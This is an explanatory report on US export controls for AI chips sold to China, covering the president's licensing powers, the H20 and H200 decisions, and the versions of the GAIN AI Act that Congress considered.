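# Bills in Congress since 2025 to write AI chip export limits into law and restrict presidential relief

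## How the United States licenses AI chips for China, and what the president controls

AI chips are processors built to do the large amounts of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Two American companies, Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD, design the chips at issue between the United States and China, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them. Since 2022 the United States has required an export license to send the most powerful of these chips to China. An export license is government permission to send a controlled item to a given buyer or country. The executive branch wrote these limits. In 2025 it also showed how easily it could loosen them, and members of Congress from both parties began drafting bills to put the limits into statute.

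The GAIN AI Act would give American buyers priority over Chinese ones, the SAFE Chips Act would order officials to refuse licenses for chips above fixed thresholds, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would make the executive notify Congress before it grants certain licenses. The president now has nearly complete control over AI chip exports to China, which is the baseline for judging how much power each bill would take away.

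### The powers Congress delegated

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Congress has delegated much of that power to the executive branch. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, counts four comprehensive statutes since 1949 on exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The current one is the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which President Trump signed in August 2018 as part of the annual defense authorization law.

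ECRA mostly lists things the executive may do. The Secretary of Commerce, working with other departments, keeps a list of controlled items and decides which exports need a license. Commerce can attach conditions to a license and later suspend or revoke it, according to PolicyRisk's *Additional authorities*, a digest of the relevant section. The last power listed in the official text on GovInfo lets the Secretary take any other action necessary to carry out the law, unless another law prohibits it. The same section requires a license in one case, for certain exports to countries that support international terrorism, a group that does not include China. For China, ECRA states policies, such as restricting goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential, and lets officials decide which goods those are.

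The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the chip rules and decides license applications. Under a 1995 executive order, the departments of State, Defense and Energy may also review applications, and disputes among the agencies can go through a series of committees to the president. In ECRA, as published by GovInfo, Congress expressed only its "sense" that licensing should be consistent with the order, and did not make the procedure mandatory.

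The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is also exempt from most of the procedure that slows other regulators. It relied on ECRA to issue *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, as a final rule without advance notice or public comment. ECRA also exempts such decisions from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies, so critics of a chip rule have few grounds to sue.

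Officials judge every license application under a review policy, which sets their starting point. Under a presumption of denial, they start from refusal, and the applicant has to show why the sale deserves an exception. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the particular chip, buyer and use without presuming either answer. BIS can still grant a license under a presumption of denial or refuse one under case-by-case review. The policy also affects how many companies apply. When BIS adopted case-by-case review for the H200, it predicted about 100 more applications a year, because companies are less inclined to apply when they expect a refusal.

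### How the rules measure a chip

BIS sorts chips by their specifications. The main one is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, that a chip can perform at its theoretical peak. Each step counts as two operations, so the formula multiplies by 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip processes, and a chip that works at several bit lengths is assigned its highest TPP. The H200 peaks at about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Multiplying by bit length makes results at different precisions comparable, since a chip can usually do about twice as many operations at half the precision.

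Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimeters, of the chip's logic circuits made with modern three-dimensional transistors. BIS added this measure in 2023 because, under a limit on TPP alone, a buyer could have built a large computer from many small, efficient chips that were each below the limit.

The other two measures describe how fast a chip moves data. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory. A chip running a chatbot has to read much of the model from memory for each fragment of text it produces, so memory bandwidth often limits its speed more than arithmetic does. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with the rest of the machine, especially other chips. It matters most in training, where thousands of chips work on one job.

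The table compares five chips that come up throughout the debate. The H20 is a cut-down chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The B300 is a full chip from Blackwell, the generation after the H200's, and the B30A is a half-size version that Nvidia proposed for China. TPP is calculated from the makers' published peak speeds. The B30A figures are half those of the B300, and the densities for the AMD and Blackwell chips are based on estimates of their area.

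| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Chip-to-chip bandwidth (GB/s) | Within the January 2026 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | 900 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 19 | 4,800 | 900 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | about 9 | 6,000 | 896 | Yes |
| Nvidia B30A (proposed) | about 30,000 | about 37 | about 4,000 | about 900 | No |
| Nvidia B300 (full Blackwell) | about 60,000 | about 37 | 8,000 | 1,800 | No |

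The H20 shows how a chip designer responds to a published threshold. Under the rules of October 2023, a data-center chip fell into the strictest class at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 if its density reached 5.92. A less strict class began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, fell into neither class. But Nvidia kept its memory fast. The H20 has about 15 percent of the H200's TPP and more than 80 percent of its memory bandwidth, so it runs trained models much better than one would expect from its TPP.

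### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration moved to stop H20 sales to China. It did not publish a new rule, but informed Nvidia that chips with the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth now needed a license for China. In July it reversed itself and assured Nvidia that it would grant licenses. In August Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would pay 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed sales. China then directed its companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns. Khawam thinks the likelier motives were to protect domestic chipmakers and to press for a better chip.

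Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea in October 2025. Trump said they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, though not the most advanced Blackwells, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States. Measured by TPP, the H200 is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20, which the administration had tried to block in April. Khawam observes that the administration was now using national security controls as a flexible tool of trade policy, though American officials had long held that such controls were not negotiable.

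BIS turned the announcement into a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026. For buyers in China or Macau, the rule moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The TPP of AMD's MI325X is just under that limit. Exporters must disclose interconnect bandwidth, but the rule doesn't limit it.

To qualify, an exporter must certify that it meets several conditions. The total TPP of a given chip sent to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the total TPP of that chip shipped to customers for use in the United States since it first went on sale, so the cap rises with American sales. Khawam estimates that this would allow nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, roughly twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay any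 American order or divert factory capacity from American customers. The GAIN AI Act would have written a different form of this requirement into law.

The chips also may not go to military or intelligence users or to anyone on the government's blacklists, and these users may not access them over the internet. The buyer must describe its physical security and its "know your customer" checks, the procedures it uses to screen the people who rent its computers. The exporter must list the remote users it expects from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. An independent American laboratory must confirm the specifications of every shipment before it leaves, but the laboratory may do this by testing a sample from each batch.

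The United States collects the 25 percent charge as a tariff when the chips enter the country on their way to China. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and a direct shipment from there to China would still face a presumption of denial because the easier review covers only exports from the United States, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The administration imposed the tariff at the same time as it eased the review, and used the same performance thresholds for both, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The import step matters legally because ECRA forbids fees for processing a license application and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but a tariff is a tax on imports. Critics have still questioned whether this arrangement is legal.

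The executive has also tightened the rules on its own authority. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule on remote access, aimed at Chinese companies that rent computing power from data centers abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the main provision requires a license when an exporter knows that its chips will go into a data center providing more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate (about 760 H200s) to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also extends license requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. BIS took public comments only after the rule was in force. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence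 Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, so the president also controls which officials draft chip policy.

The same November rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips that the outgoing Biden administration had issued in January 2025. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, but left it in the regulations for another eighteen months.

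### Where H200 sales stand

Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China, as Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, told investors on November 17, 2026 (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family to China in the quarter that ended on October 25.

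By May, Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, so American permission was not what held up deliveries. In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China or Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, after Beijing began granting import licenses case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the United States was understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, and that most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

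AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by early November while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so Chinese policy was holding these chips back. The 600,000 figure is uncertain. If Kessler was right in July, nearly all of the stock arrived afterwards, and $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, far below what an H200 sells for. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stock as sales or the estimate is too high.

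Politics in both Washington and Beijing have since turned against further sales. A week after Nvidia confirmed the halt, the administration blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. A Beijing consultant quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026) expected the Congress that takes office in January 2027 to push for tighter chip limits. However, the January 2026 rule remains in force and does not prevent Nvidia from resuming shipments under valid licenses.

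### The case for selling, and the reply

As White House AI and crypto czar, David Sacks made the administration's main argument for selling AI chips to China, which is that Chinese developers will use somebody's chips and the United States is better off if those chips are American. On this view, refusing to sell would give the Chinese market to Chinese companies such as Huawei and Cambricon, and they would use the revenue American firms lost to develop better chips. Selling would keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware, which would give the United States leverage. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* collects remarks in which Trump gave his own reasons, citing jobs, manufacturing and the benefit to taxpayers.

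Critics answer that China's greatest shortage is computing power. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, calls the shortage of advanced chips the main obstacle keeping China from overtaking the United States in AI. Some Chinese researchers largely agree. In January 2026, Alibaba's top AI scientist put the chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years at 20 percent at most, and mainly blamed the shortage of computing power. If the critics are right, 900,000 H200s would relieve China's main constraint faster than Huawei could.

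The other dispute is over whether the conditions on a sale can be enforced. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found serious difficulties in verifying what exporters must certify. Chips can be moved again once they are inside China, and the most likely buyers have documented ties to its military. The Defense Department lists Tencent, one of the approved buyers, as a Chinese military company. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that the rule inadvertently proves that no policy of selling AI chips to China can be permissive, workable, enforceable and safe all at once, and that the only sensible course is to sell none. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has defended the terms, telling Congress in February that Nvidia had to accept them.

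Events in 2026 have weakened Sacks's argument more than the critics'. Sacks assumes that a supply of American chips weakens China's drive to make its own. But when China was offered the H200, Beijing rationed it and reportedly made companies buy domestic chips alongside the imports. Sacks was already saying in January that China was rejecting the chip, according to Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, described imports as a means of catching up, which is nearly the opposite of depending on them. The critics are right that Chinese demand for chips is strong. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times its price a year earlier. But the surge in computing power they warned of has not happened, because Beijing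 stopped most of the chips at the border. McGuire thinks this refusal is a negotiating tactic, in which case the surge may only be delayed.

### Why there is nothing to waive

No act of Congress forbids selling an H200 or a B300 to China. BIS restricts sales of Blackwell chips, such as the B300, through a regulation and a review policy that it wrote itself. Much of American sanctions law works differently. Congress imposes a restriction and adds a waiver clause, which lets the president set the restriction aside, usually after a written finding. Such a clause can give Congress a finding to dispute or a report to demand. With AI chips, there is no statutory restriction to waive. Relief, meaning any easing of the limits, comes as a license, a rule change or a higher threshold. The president can have officials grant or withdraw it without a finding or a vote.

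That freedom matters beyond trade because a future president might want a compute deal, in which China accepts verifiable limits on AI computing power and the United States gives relief in return. No such agreement exists. The H200 arrangement was not one, because its terms bind exporters and their customers and do not cap how much computing power China may build or buy.

Under current law, the United States could carry out its side of a compute deal without new legislation. BIS could raise the TPP ceiling above 21,000, or license shipments to named data centers on condition that inspectors may visit them. It could also revoke the licenses if China broke the agreement, which would let Washington enforce the deal. But the same power would make the deal less reliable for China, because a new president could cancel licenses the last one granted. US policy can also change quickly, as when the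 H20 ban was imposed and lifted within about three months. A government planning its data centers years ahead would put little trust in such licenses, and might well prefer relief written into a statute, if Congress would ever pass one.

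## Priority for US buyers: the GAIN AI Act

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, would stop a company from selling advanced AI chips to China while American customers are still waiting for theirs. Sales would depend on the American chip market at the time, rather than on a fixed level of computing power considered too dangerous to export. The Senate passed the measure in October 2025 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law, but congressional negotiators dropped it two months later.

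Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the effort with Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. In September 2025 they filed amendment SA 3714 to the Senate's defense bill, which appears in the Congressional Record as *GAIN AI Act of 2025*. The Senate passed a revised text on October 9. Representatives John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced a standalone House bill, H.R. 5885, on October 31 (the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025*). Banks, Warren and four other senators followed on November 6 with S. 3150 (the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025*). SA 3714, H.R. 5885 and S. 3150 would each add a new section to the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA).

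### How a sale would proceed

S. 3150 is the latest version and the most detailed. Under it, a company that wanted to sell chips to a Chinese buyer would go through these steps:

1. The seller publishes a notice that gives American buyers a chance to ask about the chips.
2. It waits at least 15 business days for them to respond.
3. It gives preference to any American buyer that asks for all or some of the chips and takes "material steps" to complete the purchase within another 15 business days.
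4. It applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for an export license and certifies that it has done all this.
5. In the same application it certifies that it has no backlog of American orders, and that it cannot reasonably foresee the sale causing one, or cutting critical production capacity for American buyers, in the 12 months after export.
6. It also certifies that foreign buyers are not getting a better price or better terms than Americans.

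Under every version of the bill, BIS "shall deny" a license application that lacks the certification and can make no exceptions. *The GAIN AI Act in Context*, from the American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, describes this less strictly, as a presumption of denial. If the seller certifies everything, BIS reviews the application and may still refuse the license on security grounds.

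The versions differ on what Americans would learn about a pending sale. Under SA 3714, the notice would have had to state the price and quantity, and an American could have bought on the same terms. BIS would also have run an online portal where sellers posted intended sales and buyers responded. Small requests could have been combined to match the full quantity on offer, so a university that wanted 50 chips could have taken part in a sale of 50,000. S. 3150 has no portal, and sellers need not publish prices, delivery schedules or customer names. That protects trade secrets but leaves unclear what price an American would pay. H.R. 5885 lets Americans buy on the terms offered and lets BIS decide how much of those terms the seller must reveal.

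The text that the Senate passed also required the seller to affirm that foreign buyers would not use the chips to compete with Americans outside the buyers' home market, according to *“America First” for AI Chips*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. This condition applied whether or not chips were scarce. Alibaba rents out computing power in Southeast Asia, where it competes with Amazon and Microsoft, and Nvidia could not easily promise that chips sold to Alibaba would play no part in that business. The Senate's text might therefore have worked as a lasting ban on sales to Chinese cloud companies. SA 3714 did not contain this condition, and the sponsors left it out of both later bills.

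### Which chips and which buyers

| | SA 3714 (September 2025) | H.R. 5885 (October 2025) | S. 3150 (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports that need a license | Worldwide, except to three groups of mostly friendly countries | To companies located or headquartered in a country of concern, or with a parent there | Same as H.R. 5885 |
| Exports that need the certification | To countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo and to countries of concern | All exports that need a license | All exports that need a license |
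| Country of concern | Hosts, or intends to host, a military or intelligence facility tied to an embargoed country | On BIS's arms-embargo or terrorism lists, plus Hong Kong and Macau | Same as H.R. 5885 |
| Time for US buyers to respond | 15 business days | 15 days | 15 business days |
| Definition of backlog | None | A documented US request that the seller cannot fill in a standard time | Nearly the same as H.R. 5885 |
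| Chips not designed or marketed for data centers | Included | Excluded | Excluded |
| Exemption for trusted US companies | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for BIS to write the rules | 90 days | 120 days | 90 days |

All three texts cover any chip that meets at least one of several tests. Two tests copy the thresholds for total processing performance (TPP) and performance density from the less strict class in BIS's October 2023 rules. A chip is also covered if its memory bandwidth reaches 1,400 gigabytes per second, its interconnect bandwidth reaches 1,100, or the two together reach 1,700.

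The bandwidth tests close the gap that Nvidia used when it designed the H20. The chip falls just short of both computing-power tests, but its memory bandwidth is nearly three times the limit. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, written while the Senate was debating the measure, describes it as a response to the administration's reversal on H20 sales.

H.R. 5885 and S. 3150 also cover any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. In SA 3714, that number appears only in a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion without legal force. There the senators said American policy should be to deny export licenses for the most powerful chips, including those at or above 4,800. The binding part of the amendment contained no such ban. Moolenaar's first version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), had the same statement and also used 4,800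 in its definition of an advanced chip. The separate bills dropped the statement and kept the number in the definition, where it only determines which chips go through the priority procedure. Under any of these texts, BIS could license an H200 or even a full Blackwell chip once American buyers had the chips they wanted.

Under either bill, the executive could not raise or otherwise relax these thresholds. BIS could add new technical measures after public comment, starting two years after enactment under the House bill and three years under the Senate bill.

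SA 3714 would have covered far more countries. A seller would have needed a license to ship an advanced chip almost anywhere outside the friendly countries, though the certification would have applied only to sales to embargoed countries, such as China and Russia, and to countries of concern. The Director of National Intelligence, who serves under the president, would have decided which countries were of concern because they hosted, or intended to host, an embargoed country's military or intelligence facility. Djibouti, where China has a naval base, would have been an obvious candidate.

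The later bills cover fewer countries, but they also apply to Chinese companies' operations abroad. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba would count as a Chinese buyer under S. 3150 because its parent is headquartered in China. SA 3714's requirement depended on the destination, so a sale to the same subsidiary would have needed the certification only if Singapore itself was a country of concern.

Both later bills would also benefit American cloud companies by letting a "trusted United States person" ship chips without the usual license to its own data centers abroad, except in countries of concern, as long as it kept ownership and control of the chips. To qualify, a company would have to protect the chips against theft and diversion and undergo annual audits or attest to its compliance. It could not place most of its computing power outside the United States, and owners based in countries of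 concern could hold no more than 10 percent of the company. The Senate bill adds a preference for chips from factories that support the revival of American manufacturing.

The two bills differ on which license requirements the exemption would lift. Both cite the same section of the export regulations on supercomputers and advanced chips. The House bill also cites the section on regional stability, which BIS has used to control AI chips, while the Senate bill cites the section on national security instead. Read literally, the Senate bill might still require trusted companies to get a license for many of the chips the exemption is meant to cover, and the sponsors would probably have had to correct it.

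### What counts as a backlog

The bill's effect depends mostly on what counts as a "backlog", which SA 3714 did not define. The seller would have had to certify that it had no backlog of American requests for the same chip or "a comparable circuit or product". BIS would have written the method for deciding when a backlog existed, so an administration that wanted to allow sales could have chosen a lenient method.

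Under S. 3150, a backlog exists if a seller has not filled, or will not be able to fill, an American's documented request within "commercially standard" production and delivery times. The request can be a purchase order, a contract or another ordinary commercial document that specifies quantity, price and delivery time. An expression of interest would not count. The bill sets no minimum size, so a single late order would create a backlog.

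The phrase "commercially standard" also favors the seller. If every maker of AI chips took a year to deliver, an American company's order would not be late after nine months, and the seller would have no backlog. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst cited by Transformer, suggested that waits of several months may be normal for advanced chips. If BIS accepted that view, a general shortage could lengthen the standard delivery time and hide the backlog that the bill is supposed to detect.

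S. 3150 is clearer than H.R. 5885, the House bill, about which chips are comparable. Both bills count late orders for comparable chips, but only the Senate bill ties the term to a "substantially similar production process, infrastructure, or supply". Under the House bill, a seller could argue that a weak chip and a strong one are not comparable. That argument would be harder to make under the Senate bill if both chips were made on the same production line.

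### A sale of 100,000 H20s

Suppose Nvidia wants to ship 100,000 H20s to a Chinese cloud company under S. 3150. An American cloud company has ordered 5,000 H200s, and that order is two months late by industry standards.

In the 15 business days after Nvidia publishes its notice, American buyers ask for 10,000 of the H20s and start paying for them. Nvidia must sell them those chips, which leaves 90,000 for China.

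Nvidia now has to certify that it has no backlog, but the American order for 5,000 H200s is late. The H20 is a modified version of Nvidia's H100, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), and has fewer working cores. The H200 is also based on the H100, with newer memory. TSMC makes both chips on the same production line in this example, so the H200 is a comparable chip with a similar production process. Nvidia therefore cannot truthfully sign the certification, and BIS must deny the license to export the 90,000 H20s.

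Nvidia can fix this by delivering the 5,000 H200s, but it must then meet the test for the next 12 months. S. 3150 bases what the company can foresee on the material information it has, including what it has told investors. If Nvidia's chief executive has just announced that demand will exceed supply all year, the company will struggle to certify that making more H20s for China won't delay any American order. Chip companies like to tell investors about excess demand, and under this bill such statements could prevent them from selling to China.

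If, a year later, TSMC has expanded production and Nvidia is filling every American order on time, Nvidia can publish a new notice. If no American buyer responds, Nvidia can sign the certification and BIS can approve the whole shipment. The bill therefore acts as a ban only while chips are scarce, and the ban ends without a vote in Congress or an announcement by the president.

The backlog test applies even to chips that no American wants. If the 90,000 H20s were already made, the late order would still block their export, even though stopping the sale would not produce any more H200s, because a finished H20 cannot be turned into one. SA 3714's statement of policy had the narrower aim of restricting exports while Americans were unable to get "those same chips", but its binding text also covered comparable ones.

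BIS's January 2026 rule on H200 sales also requires exporters to certify that American supply is sufficient, as Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains, but that test concerns the effect of the sale to China. Under the GAIN AI Act, a seller with a late American order would fail the test whatever caused the delay. Washington approved H200 sales under the January rule, so requiring a certification about supply does not necessarily stop exports, but the GAIN AI Act's wording would have made that certification much harder to give.

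### What the president would lose

SA 3714, H.R. 5885 and S. 3150 contain no waiver, so the president could not order BIS to grant a license if the seller could not make the required certification. That certification does not depend on China's conduct. Suppose a president promised China 100,000 H200s a year in return for verifiable limits on its AI computing power. The United States could not deliver the chips during a shortage, even if inspectors found that China had kept every term. If there were a glut, the measures would not block the sale, and the president could approve it without any deal.

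Any American buyer could also claim chips meant for China by responding to the notice, and an AI company might do so partly to keep the chips from a Chinese rival. The later bills would require BIS to write rules for bad-faith requests from Americans, but a company that actually buys the chips is acting in good faith whatever its motive.

The executive would keep some influence over the details, because BIS would write the guidance on what counts as a backlog, a loss of capacity or a better price. BIS would have to deny an application that lacks a certification, but no version of the bill expressly requires it to deny one whose certification looks doubtful. It could accept a generous reading of the facts, and the main check on the seller would be the penalties for misrepresentation. An American company whose order is late would have trouble challenging the license in court, because ECRA exempts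 most BIS decisions from the usual judicial review.

The later bills have a larger gap in how they define a country of concern. They refer to BIS's own lists and separately name only Hong Kong and Macau. Mainland China is covered because it is on the list of countries under a US arms embargo. If courts read the bills as following later changes to that list, BIS could remove mainland China from the GAIN AI Act's coverage by regulation. This is a remote possibility because it would disrupt many other controls that rely on the same list, but Congress could have prevented it by naming China.

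### Was there a shortage to fix?

Nvidia's main objection was that the bill addressed "a problem that does not exist". The company argued this against the early Senate text and again in December, when it said there was no evidence that American buyers were failing to get high-end chips on time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had also denied in July 2025 that chips were in short supply.

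Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made this position harder to defend. Transformer quotes an earnings call on which he reported the buzz that "everything is sold out" and described AI startups scrambling for capacity. Nvidia later explained that this referred to renting chips in the cloud, not buying them. The distinction is fair, since a cloud company can run out of computers to rent while its supplier still has chips to sell. But cloud companies that have rented out everything normally order more chips, so a rental shortage tends to lead to a shortage of chips for sale.

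Gregory Allen, an adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, took the opposite view. He argued that since 2022 customers had wanted many more Nvidia chips than TSMC could make, so any chip sold to China would have left another customer without one. If he is right, the GAIN AI Act would have worked as a nearly complete ban on sales to China for three years.

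*Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025), from Brookings, another Washington think tank, argued that electricity was becoming a tighter limit than chips. It quoted Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, and Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, both of whom named power as a constraint in October 2025. Jassy added that the bottleneck might later move to chips. The quotes are good evidence that chips were not the only problem, but a weak argument against the bill. If American companies lack the power to run more chips, they will not place orders that Nvidia cannot fill, so Nvidia can sign the certification.

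The same reply applies to Nvidia. A company with no American backlog would lose a few weeks to the notice period and take on some legal risk, but it could still sell to China. The bill would seriously harm Nvidia only if there was a shortage, which Nvidia denied. This reply does not apply to the text the Senate passed, because that text's condition on foreign competition applied with or without a shortage.

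Nvidia also argued that H20 sales had "no impact" on its ability to supply other products. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supported the bill, answered that Nvidia makes the chips in the same factories with the same components, and could make more Blackwells instead of H20s. The Congressional Research Service describes the H20 as a modified H100, which supports McGrail's argument. Nvidia's claim holds for chips it has already made, but making new H20s uses factory space and memory that could be used for other products.

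### Would the bill damage the market?

Brookings's other objections were to S. 3150 and H.R. 5885. It argued that a Chinese buyer would have less reason to negotiate seriously, knowing that an American buyer could take the chips at the last minute. It also said that public notice of pending sales would push prices down and help foreign competitors, who could use the information in their own talks with the same buyers.

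The point about negotiation is sound, and it applies to governments as well as companies. The point about prices is strongest against SA 3714, which required sellers to publish the price and quantity. S. 3150 expressly protects pricing data and customer names, so a rival would learn only that Nvidia wanted to sell some chips to a country of concern. Under H.R. 5885, BIS would decide how much to reveal. It is also unclear why American priority would lower prices in a shortage, since the right to step in adds buyers for the same chips, which normally does not make them cheaper.

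Brookings is more persuasive on the vague language. A seller might fail to predict a shortage caused by a supplier, and officials could later decide that the seller should have known. S. 3150 offers some protection by limiting the test to what the company knew. But "commercially standard" delivery times are still open to dispute, and a company might give up a lawful sale for fear of penalties for a false certification.

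Chinese law adds to the seller's difficulty. The Congressional Research Service reports that China's antitrust regulator set conditions in 2020 requiring Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its chips. In September 2025 the regulator announced that Nvidia had violated its conditions. China can also require foreign chip companies to treat Chinese buyers the same as others. American export limits already conflicted with these obligations, but the GAIN AI Act would go further by requiring Nvidia to serve Chinese customers last.

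In CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers*, trade attorney Thomas Howell called the Senate-passed text protectionism because it rationed less advanced chips to favor American customers without showing that those chips threatened national security. The sponsors would probably agree that it favored American customers, since Banks promoted it as "American first". But Howell was wrong to describe such chips as not otherwise restricted for Chinese users. The H20 had needed a license since April 2025, although the administration had agreed to grant one.

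Howell and Nvidia both compared the measure to the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. The comparison suits SA 3714, which would require licenses for most of the world. It fits the later bills much less well, because they require licenses only for buyers tied to countries of concern and would free trusted American companies from some existing requirements elsewhere. Nvidia had also warned of harm to every industry that uses "mainstream computing chips", and the American Action Forum had worried about gaming chips. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card, exceeds SA 3714's memory limit. The sponsors responded in the later bills by excluding chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers.

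The American Action Forum argued that startups and universities go without chips mainly because they cannot afford them, while a few large cloud companies buy most of the supply. The revisions did not solve this problem. Warren had promoted the bill as help for small businesses and startups, but the later bills forbid officials to choose among American buyers, so a seller could comply by selling all the chips to Microsoft. SA 3714's portal for combining small orders would have helped a little more. Startups might still benefit indirectly if more chips in American data centers made computing power cheaper to rent.

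The Forum also cited estimates that South Korean companies could gain $21 billion in sales, European ones $15 billion and Taiwanese ones $14 billion if American chipmakers retreated from international markets. Those estimates are for a much wider retreat than this bill would cause. According to the Forum, China accounted for 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024 and 24 percent of AMD's, so AMD had more to lose relative to its size.

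### The fight over the fiscal 2026 defense bill

Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, gave the measure its best chance of becoming law. On September 4, 2025, he proposed a large amendment to the defense bill that included the chip language, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025). In the House, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi offered their own amendment, but it never got a floor vote, and the defense bill the House passed in September had no such provision.

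The White House tried to stop the measure before the Senate voted. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reported on September 26 that David Sacks had urged Republican senators to drop it. The administration feared that the bill would undercut its plan to spread American chips around the world and conflict with its recent agreements on sales to China. Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, also lobbied against it.

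The leading AI developers stood to gain from the bill, but Transformer found that none had made a formal public statement on it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did openly support export controls in general. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that backed the bill, thought the developers were afraid of Nvidia: "They can move you to the back of the line." Microsoft did support the bill, according to Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips*. As a large buyer of chips with data centers around the world, it could gain from both the priority rule and the exemption for trusted companies.

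The Senate passed the defense bill, which included the GAIN AI Act, by 77 votes to 20 on October 9. Supporters treated the result as a major victory, and MacKenzie, in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, linked the act to Nvidia's work on the B30A, a more powerful chip for China. But the act was in a package of noncontroversial amendments, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025), and never had its own vote. LegiScan's *US SB2296* (2025) shows that several contested amendments needed 60 votes that day, and one failed 53 to 43. The GAIN AI Act did not have to reach that threshold, so the 77 votes are weak evidence of how many senators would have defended it against the White House.

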